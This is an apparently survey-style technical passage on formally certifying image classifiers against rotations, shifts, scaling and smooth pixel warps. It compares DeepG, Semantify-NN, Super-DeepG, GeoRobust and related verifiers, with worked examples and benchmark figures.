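The pixel in the example is black at 0° and at 90° but turns white in between, which testing only those two angles would miss. Testing more closely spaced angles can still miss such changes. Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations in steps of 2°. In an ImageNet photograph, a one-pixel-wide line pointing away from the centre sweeps past a pixel 140 pixels out within about 0.8° of rotation, so that pixel can be black at two neighbouring test angles and white halfway between them.

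When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the rotation angles at which ImageNet networks misclassified individual photographs, the errors often fell in several separate ranges, with correct answers in between. A network that is correct at both ends of an interval may therefore still be wrong inside it. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) also rules out certification by grid search, because the transformation parameters are continuous. A proof has to cover every angle in an interval at once, for example with linear bounds on the pixel values.

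When a threat model allows only finitely many images, running the network on all of them can fully prove robustness. For example, an attacker who may shift a picture only by whole pixels, up to three in each direction, can produce 49 images. Rotation with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the value of the closest pixel, also produces finitely many images, because a pixel's value changes only when its source point moves closer to a different pixel. With bilinear interpolation, the same range of angles produces infinitely many images.

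### Padding and interpolation are part of the guarantee

A certificate for bilinear rotation does not cover nearest-neighbour rotation, even over the same angles, because the two methods produce different images. Bilinear interpolation also blurs the image. For example, shifting the white bar by half a pixel turns it into two columns of mid-grey. Because of interpolation error, rotating an image and then rotating it back does not restore it exactly, which complicates randomized smoothing.

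Rotating, shifting or shrinking a picture also requires values from outside its border, which have to be filled in. In the 10° rotation, the pixel at (−1, 2) takes its value from a point slightly above the top row. The new value is 0.31 if the space outside is black and 0.36 if the picture is mirrored at its border. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped markedly when they trained a network with black padding and tested it with mirrored padding, or the other way round. Choosing one of the two paddings at random for each training image roughly matched the better of the two results.

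Black is the usual padding, and *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses it by default. For rotations, Li and colleagues avoid depending on a padding rule by blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. Rotating the image about its centre never moves outside points into this circle, so the guarantee holds for every padding rule. In a square image, however, the classifier loses the corners, about 21% of the area.

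### A separate displacement for every pixel

A vector field deformation replaces the single rule with a displacement vector τ(x, y) for each pixel:

new value at (x, y) = I((x, y) + τ(x, y)).

The vector τ(x, y) points from pixel (x, y) of the new image to the place in the original that supplies the pixel's value. Every parametric transformation of coordinates is a special case, in which τ(x, y) is the source point from the table minus (x, y).

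Without limits, a warp could turn the picture into almost anything. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, therefore impose two conditions:

- **Displacement bound:** no vector is longer than δ. They measure length in the l_1, l_2 or l_∞ norm, so the points a pixel can draw on form a diamond, a disc or a square.
- **Smoothness bound:** the vectors of two pixels that share a side differ by at most γ in each coordinate.

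Both conditions come from the attacks. Alaifari and colleagues measured the size of a warp by the length of its longest vector. The attack by Xiao and colleagues minimises a quantity that includes a penalty for differences between neighbouring vectors. This penalty discourages rough warps but doesn't exclude them. A certificate must cover a fixed set of warps, so Ruoss and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit.

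The displacement bound alone is not enough. Suppose each pixel of the bar picture may take its value from any point up to one pixel away. If the white pixels take their values from the black column on their right and the other pixels stay the same, the bar disappears. The set therefore contains the empty picture, the same defect that ruled out large l_p balls. If the two columns beside the bar take their values from it instead, the bar becomes three times as wide. A Wasserstein perturbation could do neither, because it conserves total intensity. If the displacements vary from pixel to pixel, the result is ragged and pixelated, and Ruoss and colleagues show a digit visibly damaged in this way.

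The smoothness bound prevents the erasure. Along each row, the source points pass from the left of the bar to its right, and those of neighbouring pixels are at most 1 + γ apart horizontally. At least one source point therefore lies within (1 + γ)/2 of the bar's centre, so some pixel in every row keeps a brightness of at least (1 − γ)/2. For γ = 0.1 that is 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 that remains after a half-pixel shift. The bar can be erased completely only if γ reaches 1.

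Alaifari and colleagues point out that different vector fields can produce the same image. For instance, small displacements within an area of uniform brightness do not change the image. An image therefore belongs to the threat model if at least one permitted field produces it.

### Shifts and rotations as warps

In a translation, every pixel has the same displacement, so γ is 0. In a rotation by θ, a pixel at distance r from the centre moves by 2r sin(θ/2), and neighbouring displacements differ by sin θ in one coordinate and 1 − cos θ in the other. For angles up to 90°, sin θ is the larger of these, so the required γ is sin θ. The table gives the straight-line displacement of a corner pixel for four small changes.

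| Change | γ | Corner moves, 28 × 28 image | Corner moves, 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.087 | 1.7 | 13.8 |
| Enlargement by 5% | 0.048 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Shearing by 5% | 0.050 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

The smoothness needed for a rotation doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the largest displacement grows in proportion to it. A δ large enough to include the 5° rotation of the bigger image also lets a pixel near the centre move by almost 14 pixels, although the rotation hardly moves it. Ruoss and colleagues therefore recommend specialised methods for threat models that consist only of rotations. The obstacle is the large displacements. Under their definition, the difference between neighbouring pixels' displacements is the same everywhere and small for small angles, so a small rotation doesn't need the large γ that they attribute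 to a singularity at its centre.

Their definition, like that of Alaifari and colleagues, excludes fields that draw on points outside the image. A uniform shift always draws on such points along one side, so with γ = 0 the only permitted field leaves the picture unchanged. A picture with a blank border can still shift if the displacement fades out across the border. With four blank pixels on each side, a shift of 0.4 pixels needs γ = 0.1.

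### A few parameters or thousands

A rotation has one parameter, the attack of Engstrom and colleagues has three, and the compositions above have up to five. A free warp has two parameters per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 100,352 for a 224 × 224 photograph. The smoothness bound restricts the values of these parameters but does not reduce their number.

The worst combination of rotation and shift is hard to find by following gradients, even though it has few parameters, because the network's loss has many local maxima where the search can get stuck. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps left an ordinary network with 63% accuracy, while the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 20% and the worst from the full grid of transformations reduced it to 3%. Gradient methods did much better on free warps, where the attacks of Xiao and colleagues and of Alaifari and colleagues succeeded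 almost every time.

Having few parameters makes proofs easier because a verifier can split the parameter range into small pieces and certify each piece separately. For example, it can cut a 60° range of angles into 60 pieces of one degree. But cutting each of five parameters into ten pieces gives 100,000 combinations, and halving the range of every displacement coordinate in an MNIST digit would give 2¹⁵⁶⁸.

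## Deterministic proofs for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation

To certify a rotation, a verifier needs bounds on every pixel's value that hold for all the allowed angles. It can then propagate those bounds through the network as it would for an l_p ball. Making the bounds tight enough is hard because a pixel's value changes nonlinearly with the angle, with abrupt changes in slope. The deterministic methods differ mainly in how they compute the pixel bounds and how finely they divide the range of angles.

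### Why interval bounds are too loose

The simplest approach applies interval arithmetic to each operation in turn, from the sine and cosine to the final interpolated sum. For the pixel at (−1, 1) of the bar picture and all angles from 0° to 45°, the source point's column lies between −1 and 0, and its row between 0.707 and 1.707. The weight on the white column can reach 1, and the weights on rows 0, 1 and 2 can reach 0.293, 1 and 0.707. At any one angle the row weights add to 1, but interval arithmetic takes each maximum separately, and these add to 2, so the upper bound on the pixel is twice the value of white.

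The problem remains even if the bound is clipped at white or the range of every pixel is exact. Suppose the bar moves right by v pixels, where v is between 0 and 1. The column it leaves has the value 1 − v, and the column it enters has the value v. Each value ranges from 0 to 1, so a box built from separate ranges includes a picture in which both columns are black and the bar has vanished. Verification over this box would require the classifier to give the empty picture the same label as the bar, which no useful classifier would do. Bounds that are linear in v describe both columns exactly and exclude the empty picture.

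The bounds are loose both because error accumulates when operations are bounded one at a time and because constant bounds ignore how the pixels depend on the parameter. Balunović and colleagues measured the two effects by comparing interval bounds, linear bounds computed one operation at a time, and linear bounds fitted to the whole transformation. These certified 0%, 14% and 90% of images for translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, and 0%, 23% and 75% for scaling by up to 4%. Keeping the dependence on the parameter helps, but most of the gain comes from bounding the whole transformation at once.

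### Transformations as extra network layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduces Semantify-NN, a tool that adds layers in front of the classifier. These layers take the transformation's parameters as input and output the transformed image, with the original pixel values built in as constants. The combined network therefore preserves how the pixels depend on those parameters. It has one or two inputs instead of hundreds, and an existing l_p verifier can bound its output over a range of parameters.

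One extra ReLU layer can perform changes in brightness and contrast exactly. A contrast change c and a brightness change b turn a pixel value x into z = (1 + c)x + b, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and this clipping equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Hue changes can also be written with a few ReLUs. On a CIFAR-10 network, with hue measured on a circle of length 6, bounding each pixel separately certified an average hue change of 0.028. The added layers raised this to 0.347, and splitting the hue range into pieces raised it to 0.974. A grid search found successful attacks at 1.456 on average.

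Rotation is much harder. The influence of one original pixel on one rotated pixel is zero at most angles but rises to as much as 1 within a narrow range, and straight lines fit such a spike badly. Without refinement, the average certified angle was 0.63° for one MNIST network and 0.006° for a CIFAR-10 network. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that good results would need around 40,000 pieces.

Their remedy, implicit splitting, saves part of that work. The verifier cuts a range of angles into, for example, 100 pieces, computes each neuron's range on every piece, and merges the 100 ranges for each neuron. It then builds one set of linear bounds from the merged ranges instead of 100 sets. With 100 pieces inside every half-degree interval, the average certified angle on the MNIST network rose to 46.2°, close to the 51.4° at which the grid-search attack succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the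 certified angles were 14.8° and 10.7°, while the attack succeeded at 37.5° and 30.8°. These averages come from 200 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the attacker's target.

Semantify-NN also certifies a slightly different rotation from the one used elsewhere. It weights the original pixels by their straight-line distance from the source point rather than by the bilinear rule, and it extends the border pixels outward rather than padding with black. It adds no layers for translation, because it allows only whole-pixel shifts and checks every one.

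### Fitting a line to the whole transformation

DeepG, the system of Balunović and colleagues, skips the intermediate operations. For each pixel and each piece of the parameter range, it looks for a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the parameters κ. The lower bound must satisfy

w·κ + b ≤ the pixel's value at κ, for every κ in the piece,

and should lie as close to the pixel's curve as possible on average. The search for the lower bound has three steps, and the upper bound mirrors them.

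1. Sample some parameter values, compute the pixel's value at each, and use linear programming to find the line that stays on or below all the samples with the smallest average gap. This line may cross the curve between samples.
2. Find the greatest amount by which the line exceeds the curve anywhere in the piece, to within a tolerance ε.
3. Lower the line by that amount plus ε.

The MNIST pixel from earlier has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at rotations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. For angles φ from 0 to π/4, linear programming gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which touches the curve at the first and last samples. This line isn't a valid lower bound because at φ = 0 it exceeds 1, the maximum pixel value. With ε = 0.02, the second step returns a violation of 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 + 0.02 from the line gives the sound lower bound 0.97 − 0.9φ.

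The proof depends on the second step, because sampling alone could miss the worst violation. DeepG uses Lipschitz optimisation, which relies on a limit to how steeply a function can change. Let f(κ) be the height of the line above the curve. If f is never steeper than G in a box of width h, then its value in that box is at most its value at the centre plus Gh/2. With several parameters, each adds its own term. DeepG repeatedly splits the box with the highest upper bound and stops when no bound exceeds the largest value found so far by more than ε.

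The slope limits G come from interval arithmetic, which was too loose for bounding pixel values. The looseness does little harm here because a limit that is too high makes DeepG split more boxes before it stops, but the final error still can't exceed ε.

Balunović and colleagues call the resulting bounds asymptotically optimal. They compare DeepG's bound with the linear lower bound that has the smallest average gap to the curve among all those valid on the piece. They prove that for every δ > 0, with enough samples, the average gap of DeepG's bound is within δ + ε of that smallest gap with high probability. The random sampling affects only how tight the bound is, because the third step makes it sound for any samples.

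The theorem compares DeepG with the best straight line, not with the curve. Between 0° and 90°, the pixel at (−1, 1) of the bar picture goes from black to white and back to black. Any upper line must be at or above the peak at 45°, so its average height is at least 1. The best lower line is 0, and taking more samples cannot improve either bound.

In practice few samples are needed. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, the lower and upper bounds were 0.032 apart on average, and the verifier certified 54.8% of images. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 cut the distance to 0.010 and raised the certified share to 96.5%, while the time to compute the bounds rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the verifier certified 98.2% of images, and computing the bounds took 46.1 seconds.

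### What DeepG certified

Balunović and colleagues passed the pixel bounds to DeepPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through the network. For comparison, they also gave DeepPoly interval bounds on the pixels, which they computed by extending an earlier method that handled only rotation. They randomly selected 100 test images per dataset and discarded those that the network misclassified without any transformation. The MNIST network had three layers and 9,618 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network had four layers and 45,216 neurons.

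| Transformation | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 5°, scaling up to 5%, contrast and brightness | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2°, shearing up to 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

The percentages are shares of the correctly classified images, so they overstate certified accuracy. For MNIST rotation, 87.8% is 86 of 98 images, and certified accuracy is 86%. For CIFAR-10 rotation, the same percentage is 65 of 74 images, and certified accuracy is 65%. The samples are also small, and a 95% confidence interval for the 87.8% on MNIST runs from about 80% to 93%.

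DeepG also handled two larger CIFAR-10 networks, for rotations of up to 2°. On one with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% accuracy, the certified share was 91.1%, compared with 1.3% for interval bounds. The other had 558,000 neurons and had been trained to tolerate interval bounds. Its certified share was 82.2% with DeepG and 77.8% with interval bounds, but its ordinary accuracy was only 40.2%. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image, while verification took 528 seconds on the smaller network and 1,652 on the larger one.

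Training mattered as much as the choice of bounds. For translations of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 12% of images on an ordinarily trained network and 46.5% on one trained with randomly shifted digits. Adding adversarial training against pixelwise noise raised the share to 77%, while noise training without the shifted digits reached 20.2%. Balunović and colleagues' explanation is that the gap between the lower and upper pixel bounds acts like noise, so a network must tolerate both shifts and noise for the proof to succeed.

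### Cutting the range into pieces

All these methods split the range of parameters into pieces, a technique called parameter splitting, and accept an image only if every piece passes.

A theorem by Mohapatra and colleagues shows why a verifier based on linear bounds can't avoid this. If one pass of such a verifier certifies a set of pictures, it also certifies every weighted average of them. A single pass over all rotations from 0° to 90° would therefore have to certify the grey cross halfway between a vertical and a horizontal bar. For a real image, such an average may belong to another class, and then the pass must fail even if the network classifies the image correctly at every angle. The theorem also applies to implicit splitting, because its pieces share one set of linear bounds. But averages of pictures that differ by only a degree of rotation look much like the pictures themselves.

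Smaller pieces tighten linear bounds much more than interval bounds. Between 0° and 10°, the value of the pixel at (−1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.189, so an interval bound is 0.189 wide. Two parallel lines 0.0035 apart can enclose the same stretch of curve. Between 0° and 1°, the interval is 0.018 wide and the lines are 0.00004 apart. Cutting the piece to a tenth therefore makes the interval about ten times narrower but the linear bounds about ninety times tighter, because the error of a line on a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the piece's width. As a result, interval methods need far more pieces than linear ones. Where the curve has a kink, the error of the linear bounds shrinks only in proportion to the piece's width.

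For one parameter, splitting the range takes little computation relative to the gain in certified images. In a later test on the MNIST network, DeepG certified 86 of 100 images for rotations of up to 30° with pieces of 6°. With pieces of 1°, it certified 98, which were all the images that the network classified correctly. The number of pieces, not the quality of the lines, therefore limited DeepG's original result for this task.

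With more parameters, the pieces form a grid, so splitting the range of each of d parameters into K pieces requires K^d runs of the verifier. For example, translation by up to one pixel in each direction, in steps of 0.2, takes 100 runs. Coarser pieces need fewer runs but loosen the bounds, which is one reason the combined transformations in the table have small ranges.

### Two lines instead of one

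*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer pieces but does more work on each. It replaces the single lower line with the maximum of several lines, and the single upper line with the minimum of several. The set of images between these bounds is still convex, and a verifier that accepts linear inequalities can use it.

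For the pixel that peaks at 45°, two upper lines can follow the rise and the fall. This reduces the average height of the enclosed region between 0° and 90° from 1 to ½. A curve with one sharp peak is the best case for two lines. Adding more lines brings the bounds closer to the convex hull of the curve, but they can never be tighter than the hull because the region must be convex. If the range is instead split at 45°, DeepG's single lines leave an average height of only 0.04 on each side, but the verifier must run twice.

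The fitting procedure follows DeepG. It divides the range into as many parts as there are lines, fits each line to the samples in its own part while keeping it below the samples everywhere, and shifts the result by its greatest violation. The experiments used two lines and the verifier Venus, which encodes the network exactly as a mixed-integer program. Each run of such a verifier takes a lot of computation, so avoiding extra runs matters more than it does for DeepPoly.

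Without splitting, using two lines instead of one raised the certified share of 50 images on a small convolutional MNIST network from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10°, and from 0% to 32% for small translations. Average times also fell, from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds in the rotation test, because tighter bounds let the solver finish sooner. On a two-layer network the difference was at most six percentage points, and on a six-layer network the method certified almost nothing.

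In the same experiments, the solver with single lines reported counterexamples to shearing for 40 of the 50 images on the two-layer network and verified the other 10. With two lines, it verified 13. If both runs used the same images, at least three of the counterexamples were images inside the loose bounds that no shear produces.

On DeepG's own tasks, with splitting, the gain was smaller. For MNIST rotation, the certified share of correctly classified images rose from 87.8% to 92.9%. Single lines with the exact verifier reached 90.8%, and the second line added the remaining 2.1 percentage points. For CIFAR-10 rotation and shearing, the exact verifier raised the share from 54.2% to 65.0%, and the second line brought it to 66.0%. Part of the verifier's gain came from extra constraints that keep pixel values within their valid range.

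### Fast intervals and networks trained for them

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) return instead to interval bounds. They compute these bounds extremely fast over many small pieces of the transformation's parameter range, and train the network so that loose bounds are good enough.

The Fast Geometric Verifier saves time by computing the source points and interpolation weights once for a given range of angles, then reusing them for every image in the batch. It can do this because they depend on the size of the image but not on its pixel values. More than 99% of the weights are zero, so the verifier stores only the nonzero ones. A graphics card can then bound all the pixels at once, and interval bound propagation carries these bounds through the network.

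This is fast enough to run at every step of training. Their method, certified geometric training, picks a random angle θ for each batch and minimises

a × (loss at θ) + (1 − a) × (worst-case loss for angles within ν of θ),

where a balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, and ν is half the width of a piece. Covering every piece for every image would be too slow, but random angles reach the whole range over the course of training.

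The comparison below is between this combination of training and verification and DeepG on adversarially trained networks. Certified accuracy is calculated over all test images, 10,000 for Yang and colleagues and 100 for DeepG.

| Transformation | DeepG: certified | DeepG: seconds | Yang and colleagues: certified | Yang and colleagues: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 86.0% | 19.1 | 94.2% | 0.00045 |
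| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels | 77.0% | 368 | 89.8% | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, rotation and scaling up to 5°/5%, contrast, brightness | 34.0% | 155 | 92.6% | 0.0048 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65.0% | 78.2 | 63.2% | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shearing up to 2°/2% | 39.0% | 18.9 | 51.0% | 0.263 |

In the CIFAR-10 rotation test, the specially trained network was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 80.5% compared with 71.2%. On DeepG's 100 images, it matched the 65%. In a test that combined small rotations, scaling, contrast and brightness, it certified 49% of those 100 images but 42.3% of the full test set, so the 100 images seem easier than average.

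Yang and colleagues identify computing the pixel bounds as the main bottleneck in earlier verifiers, but in DeepG's runs on large networks, verification took more than twenty times as long as computing the pixel bounds. These findings can both be right because the bottleneck depends on how the verifier propagates bounds through the network. Propagating intervals is fast, so a verifier that does this spends most of its time on the pixel bounds, whereas propagating linear bounds through hundreds of thousands of neurons is slow.

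The method was the first deterministic one to go beyond CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the better of two networks had a certified accuracy of 17.4% for rotations of up to 5° and 25.7% for shearing of up to 2%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 32.2% and 35.5%, respectively. In a driving test, a network predicted the steering angle from a camera image that could rotate by up to 2°. With ordinary training, the interval bounds covered every angle from hard left to hard right. With certified training, the proven range was 5.4° wide on average. The average error without rotation was also 5.4°, compared with 6.1° for an ordinary network and 4.9° for one trained with dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

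The fast verifier's guarantees depend on how the network was trained. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, it certified 19% of images for rotations of up to 10° when the range of angles was split into pieces of 0.0002°, and 23% with pieces of 0.00002°. Making the pieces ten times smaller again, which took ten million pieces and 443 seconds per image, didn't raise the share. At least 65% of the images are provably robust, and interval bounds would certify all of those in exact arithmetic if the pieces were small enough. Rounding is a likely cause of the shortfall, since angles that close together move a pixel's source point by less than 32-bit numbers can resolve.

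### The same lines in closed form

Super-DeepG, a 2026 tool by Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, keeps DeepG's linear bounds and removes the slow parts of the calculation. The team wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

DeepG calls a linear-programming solver for every pixel. Super-DeepG instead uses the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up. If the line touches the sample at θ_p, the samples to the right set its maximum slope and the samples to the left set its minimum. The average gap between the line and the samples is linear in the slope, so the best slope is one of these two limits. Super-DeepG tries every sample as the touching point and keeps the best line.

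For DeepG's MNIST pixel, the first sample is 0.98 at 0.1 radians, and the slopes from there to the other samples are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line through the first sample must not rise above any of the others, so its slope can be at most −0.9, which gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ. The last sample gives the same line, and no line through any of the three middle samples stays below all the others. This method gives the same result as the solver but needs only subtractions, divisions and comparisons, which a graphics card can do for all pixels in parallel.

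Super-DeepG also removes the loop from the correction step. It cuts the piece into N equal cells instead of repeatedly splitting the most doubtful box, computes the height of the curve above the line at each cell's centre, and takes the smallest value minus L × (cell width)/2, where L is a limit on the slope. To reach DeepG's tolerance ε, N must be at least L × (piece width)/(2ε), which is about 250 cells for MNIST rotation with a piece of 1° and a tolerance of 0.001.

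On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG and DeepG both certified 65% of 100 images for rotations of up to 10°, split into 1° pieces. Super-DeepG took 7.58 seconds per image and DeepG took 2,390, which is more than 300 times as long. Part of the difference is due to hardware, because DeepG ran on a 20-core CPU. Reducing the samples from 1,000 to 10 cut Super-DeepG's time to 1.90 seconds without changing the result. Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds for DeepG at the same 65%, on a newer machine and perhaps with other settings. Compared with that figure, Super-DeepG is about 10 times as fast with 1,000 samples and about 40 times as fast with 10.

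The methods' results on one MNIST network, for rotations of up to 30°, show how piece size interacts with the type of bound. The network classifies 98 of the 100 images correctly.

| Bounds | Piece size | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.14 |
| Two lines, exact verifier | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |
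| Fast intervals | 0.0025° | 70 | 2.81 |

At 6° the piecewise bounds win on precision. Super-DeepG overtakes them by using smaller pieces, which it can afford. (Its run at 1° is faster than the one at 6° because it used far fewer samples and cells.)

The fast interval verifier remains the better choice for networks trained for it. On the specially trained MNIST network, both verifiers certified 94%, but the interval method took 0.002 seconds per image while Super-DeepG took 0.17. The interval method was also 1.6 to 3.2 times faster on the Tiny ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, each took about a second, with the interval method using 100,000 pieces and Super-DeepG using 1,600.

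Super-DeepG also certified 18% of 100 Tiny ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5°, in 3.73 seconds each. The network had no special training for geometric changes, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 59%. The interval method certified 10% before running out of memory. For shearing and scaling, it certified 47% and 35%, nearly matching Super-DeepG's 48% and 36%.

Super-DeepG's published tests each use a single transformation, with at most two parameters. The method divides the whole piece into equal cells, N per parameter, so d parameters require N^d cells. With N = 250, translation needs 62,500 cells, and a five-parameter combination like DeepG's would need almost a trillion. DeepG splits only the boxes that might contain the worst violation, which is slower for one parameter but wastes less computation when there are several. Durand and colleagues also use Lipschitz optimisation,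 to bound pixels under changes of perspective.

### Searching the parameters directly

A rotation has one parameter, so a verifier can search over angles, rather than pixel values, for the lowest margin. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called GeoRobust, which needs only the network's outputs and so works with any architecture.

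GeoRobust uses DIRECT, a global search algorithm from 1993. It runs the network on the image transformed by the parameters at the centre of the parameter box, cuts the box into thirds, and does the same at the new centres. In each round it divides the boxes that look most promising, based on how low the margin is at the centre and how much unexplored volume the box contains. Each round divides at least one of the largest boxes, so the search eventually divides every region. GeoRobust divides more boxes per round than the original algorithm, because a graphics card can evaluate many images at once.

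If the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that some finite number K limits how fast its margin changes with the parameters, the search converges to the true minimum. With n parameters, getting within ε of that minimum may take on the order of (K/ε)^n rounds. But K is unknown for a typical network, and computing the smallest valid K is NP-hard, so a user can't tell when the search has run long enough.

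When GeoRobust stops, it calculates a lower bound on the margin by taking the lowest margin found and subtracting the steepest observed slope times the size of the box around that point. Wang and colleagues count an image as verified if this bound is positive. But the true slope between two tested points can be steeper than any observed slope. If the margin were 1 at every tested angle but fell below zero in a narrow range between two of them, every observed slope would be 0 and the bound would be 1. The bound also assumes that the true minimum lies in the box with the lowest margin found so far. After a limited number of queries, GeoRobust's "verified" result is therefore an estimate, not a sound certificate.

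DeepG searches in a similar way, but for the largest violation of a pixel's bound. The pixel's formula is short and known, so interval arithmetic can prove a limit on its slope. GeoRobust would need such a limit for the entire network.

GeoRobust gives a good estimate and takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, it reported 74.8% robust accuracy for rotations of up to 10°, the same as a dense grid search, and took 0.72 seconds per image. On ImageNet, it tested a ResNet-50, a standard photo classifier, against combinations of rotations of up to 20°, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. Accuracy fell from 74% to 46%, again the same as with grid search, in about 4.5 seconds per image. The papers on the sound methods above report no results on full-size ImageNet photographs. The agreement with grid search suggests that GeoRobust's search works well, but a grid also tests only finitely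 many transformations and can miss the same narrow failures.

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, reduce several parameters to one by following a Hilbert curve, a winding line that passes through every point of the parameter box. The margin can change more abruptly along this curve, so they use a Hölder constant in place of the slope limit. They estimate this constant during the search, and acknowledge that the method could in theory settle on a local minimum and return an incorrect answer.

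## Deterministic proofs for smooth pixel displacements

Parameter splitting works for a rotation's single angle, but not for the 1,568 displacement components of a free warp of an MNIST digit. Ruoss and colleagues instead compute the exact range of values each pixel can take, then use the smoothness bound γ to exclude combinations of values that no smooth warp can produce. Their method was the first to certify networks against vector field deformations.

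### The exact range of one pixel

The points that a pixel can draw on within the displacement bound δ form a diamond (l_1), a disc (l_2) or a square (l_∞). The pixel grid cuts this region into cells, and within each cell bilinear interpolation has the form

I(v, w) = A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,

where v and w are the horizontal and vertical coordinates and the four constants depend on the pixels at the cell's corners. For a fixed v, the value is linear in w. Starting from any interior point, we can therefore move up or down without lowering the value until we reach the boundary, and the same holds for not raising it. The highest and lowest values in each cell therefore occur on the boundary of the part that the pixel can reach.

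Suppose the pixel at (0, 0) and all its neighbours are black except the one at (1, 1), which is white. In the cell between these two pixels, the value at (v, w) is vw. For δ = 0.5, the shape of the region changes the highest value considerably.

| Displacement norm | Region | Highest value | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | Square | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| l_2 | Disc | 0.125 | (0.354, 0.354) |
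| l_1 | Diamond | 0.0625 | (0.25, 0.25) |

The square's boundary consists of horizontal and vertical segments along which the value is linear, so only their endpoints need checking. If δ is below 1, this leaves nine candidate points per pixel. Along the diamond's sloping edges, the value is a quadratic function of v, so the quadratic's turning point is also a candidate. In the example, the value is 0 at both ends of the sloping edge, and checking only the ends would miss the maximum.

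For the disc, the turning points on the arc are roots of a degree-four polynomial. Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximate roots would not guarantee soundness, but they compute the roots with the Durand–Kerner method, which is an iterative approximation. The practical risk is small, because near a turning point a small error in position changes the pixel value only by roughly the square of that error.

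The ranges of all the pixels form a box. For a greyscale image with no smoothness bound, this box is exact, meaning that each combination of values in it results from some warp, because each pixel moves independently and its value varies continuously. The problem is then like certification for an l_∞ ball, except that each pixel has its own range, which shrinks to a single value where the surroundings are uniform. Since the box is exact, a complete verifier for it is also complete for the warps.

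The box is no longer exact for colour images because a pixel's three channels share one source point. A black pixel between a red neighbour and a blue one can become half red or half blue, but the box also allows it to be both at once. To estimate the error, Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 vector fields at δ = 1 and found that the sampled pixel ranges covered 98.84% of the computed bounds on CIFAR-10 and 98.76% on ImageNet. This test compares one box with another, so it can't detect impossible colour combinations. Coverage was only 99.10% on MNIST, where the bounds are exact, which suggests that most of the shortfall comes from sampling.

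### Linking neighbouring pixels

The box is too large when the warp must be smooth. For example, suppose a picture has a white bar one pixel wide with broad black margins, and δ is 0.5. The bar's pixels can drop to half brightness and the pixels beside it can stay black, so the box contains a half-bright bar on a black background. No warp with γ = 0.1 produces that picture. To halve the bar's brightness, its pixels must take their values from points half a pixel to one side. Their neighbours on the other side must then take their values from points at least 0.4 pixels away in the same direction, which gives them a brightness of at least 0.4.

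The smoothness bound limits displacements, whereas the network sees only pixel values. Ruoss and colleagues connect the two with a lower and an upper plane for each pixel,

λ₀ + λ₁v + λ₂w ≤ pixel value ≤ μ₀ + μ₁v + μ₂w,

where v and w are now the components of that pixel's displacement. A linear program chooses each plane to have the smallest total gap to the pixel's values at the candidate points. The planes extend DeepG's linear bounds to free warps, but they don't need DeepG's search for violations between samples. Subtracting a plane from A + Bv + Cw + Dvw changes only A, B and C, so over the square the difference still has its extremes at the nine candidates. A plane that is valid at those points is valid everywhere in the square.

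DeepPoly, the linear-bound verifier that DeepG also used, reduces each bound on a neuron to a linear expression in the pixel values. Normally it would then insert the lowest or highest value of each pixel. Here it solves a linear program whose variables are the pixel values and all the displacement components, subject to the pixel ranges, the planes and

−γ ≤ v_i − v_j ≤ γ and −γ ≤ w_i − w_j ≤ γ

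for every pair of adjacent pixels i and j. A full MNIST digit has 1,512 such pairs, which gives 6,048 inequalities. An exact mixed-integer verifier can use the same constraints, but it is then no longer complete for the warps, because the planes only enclose the true pixel values.

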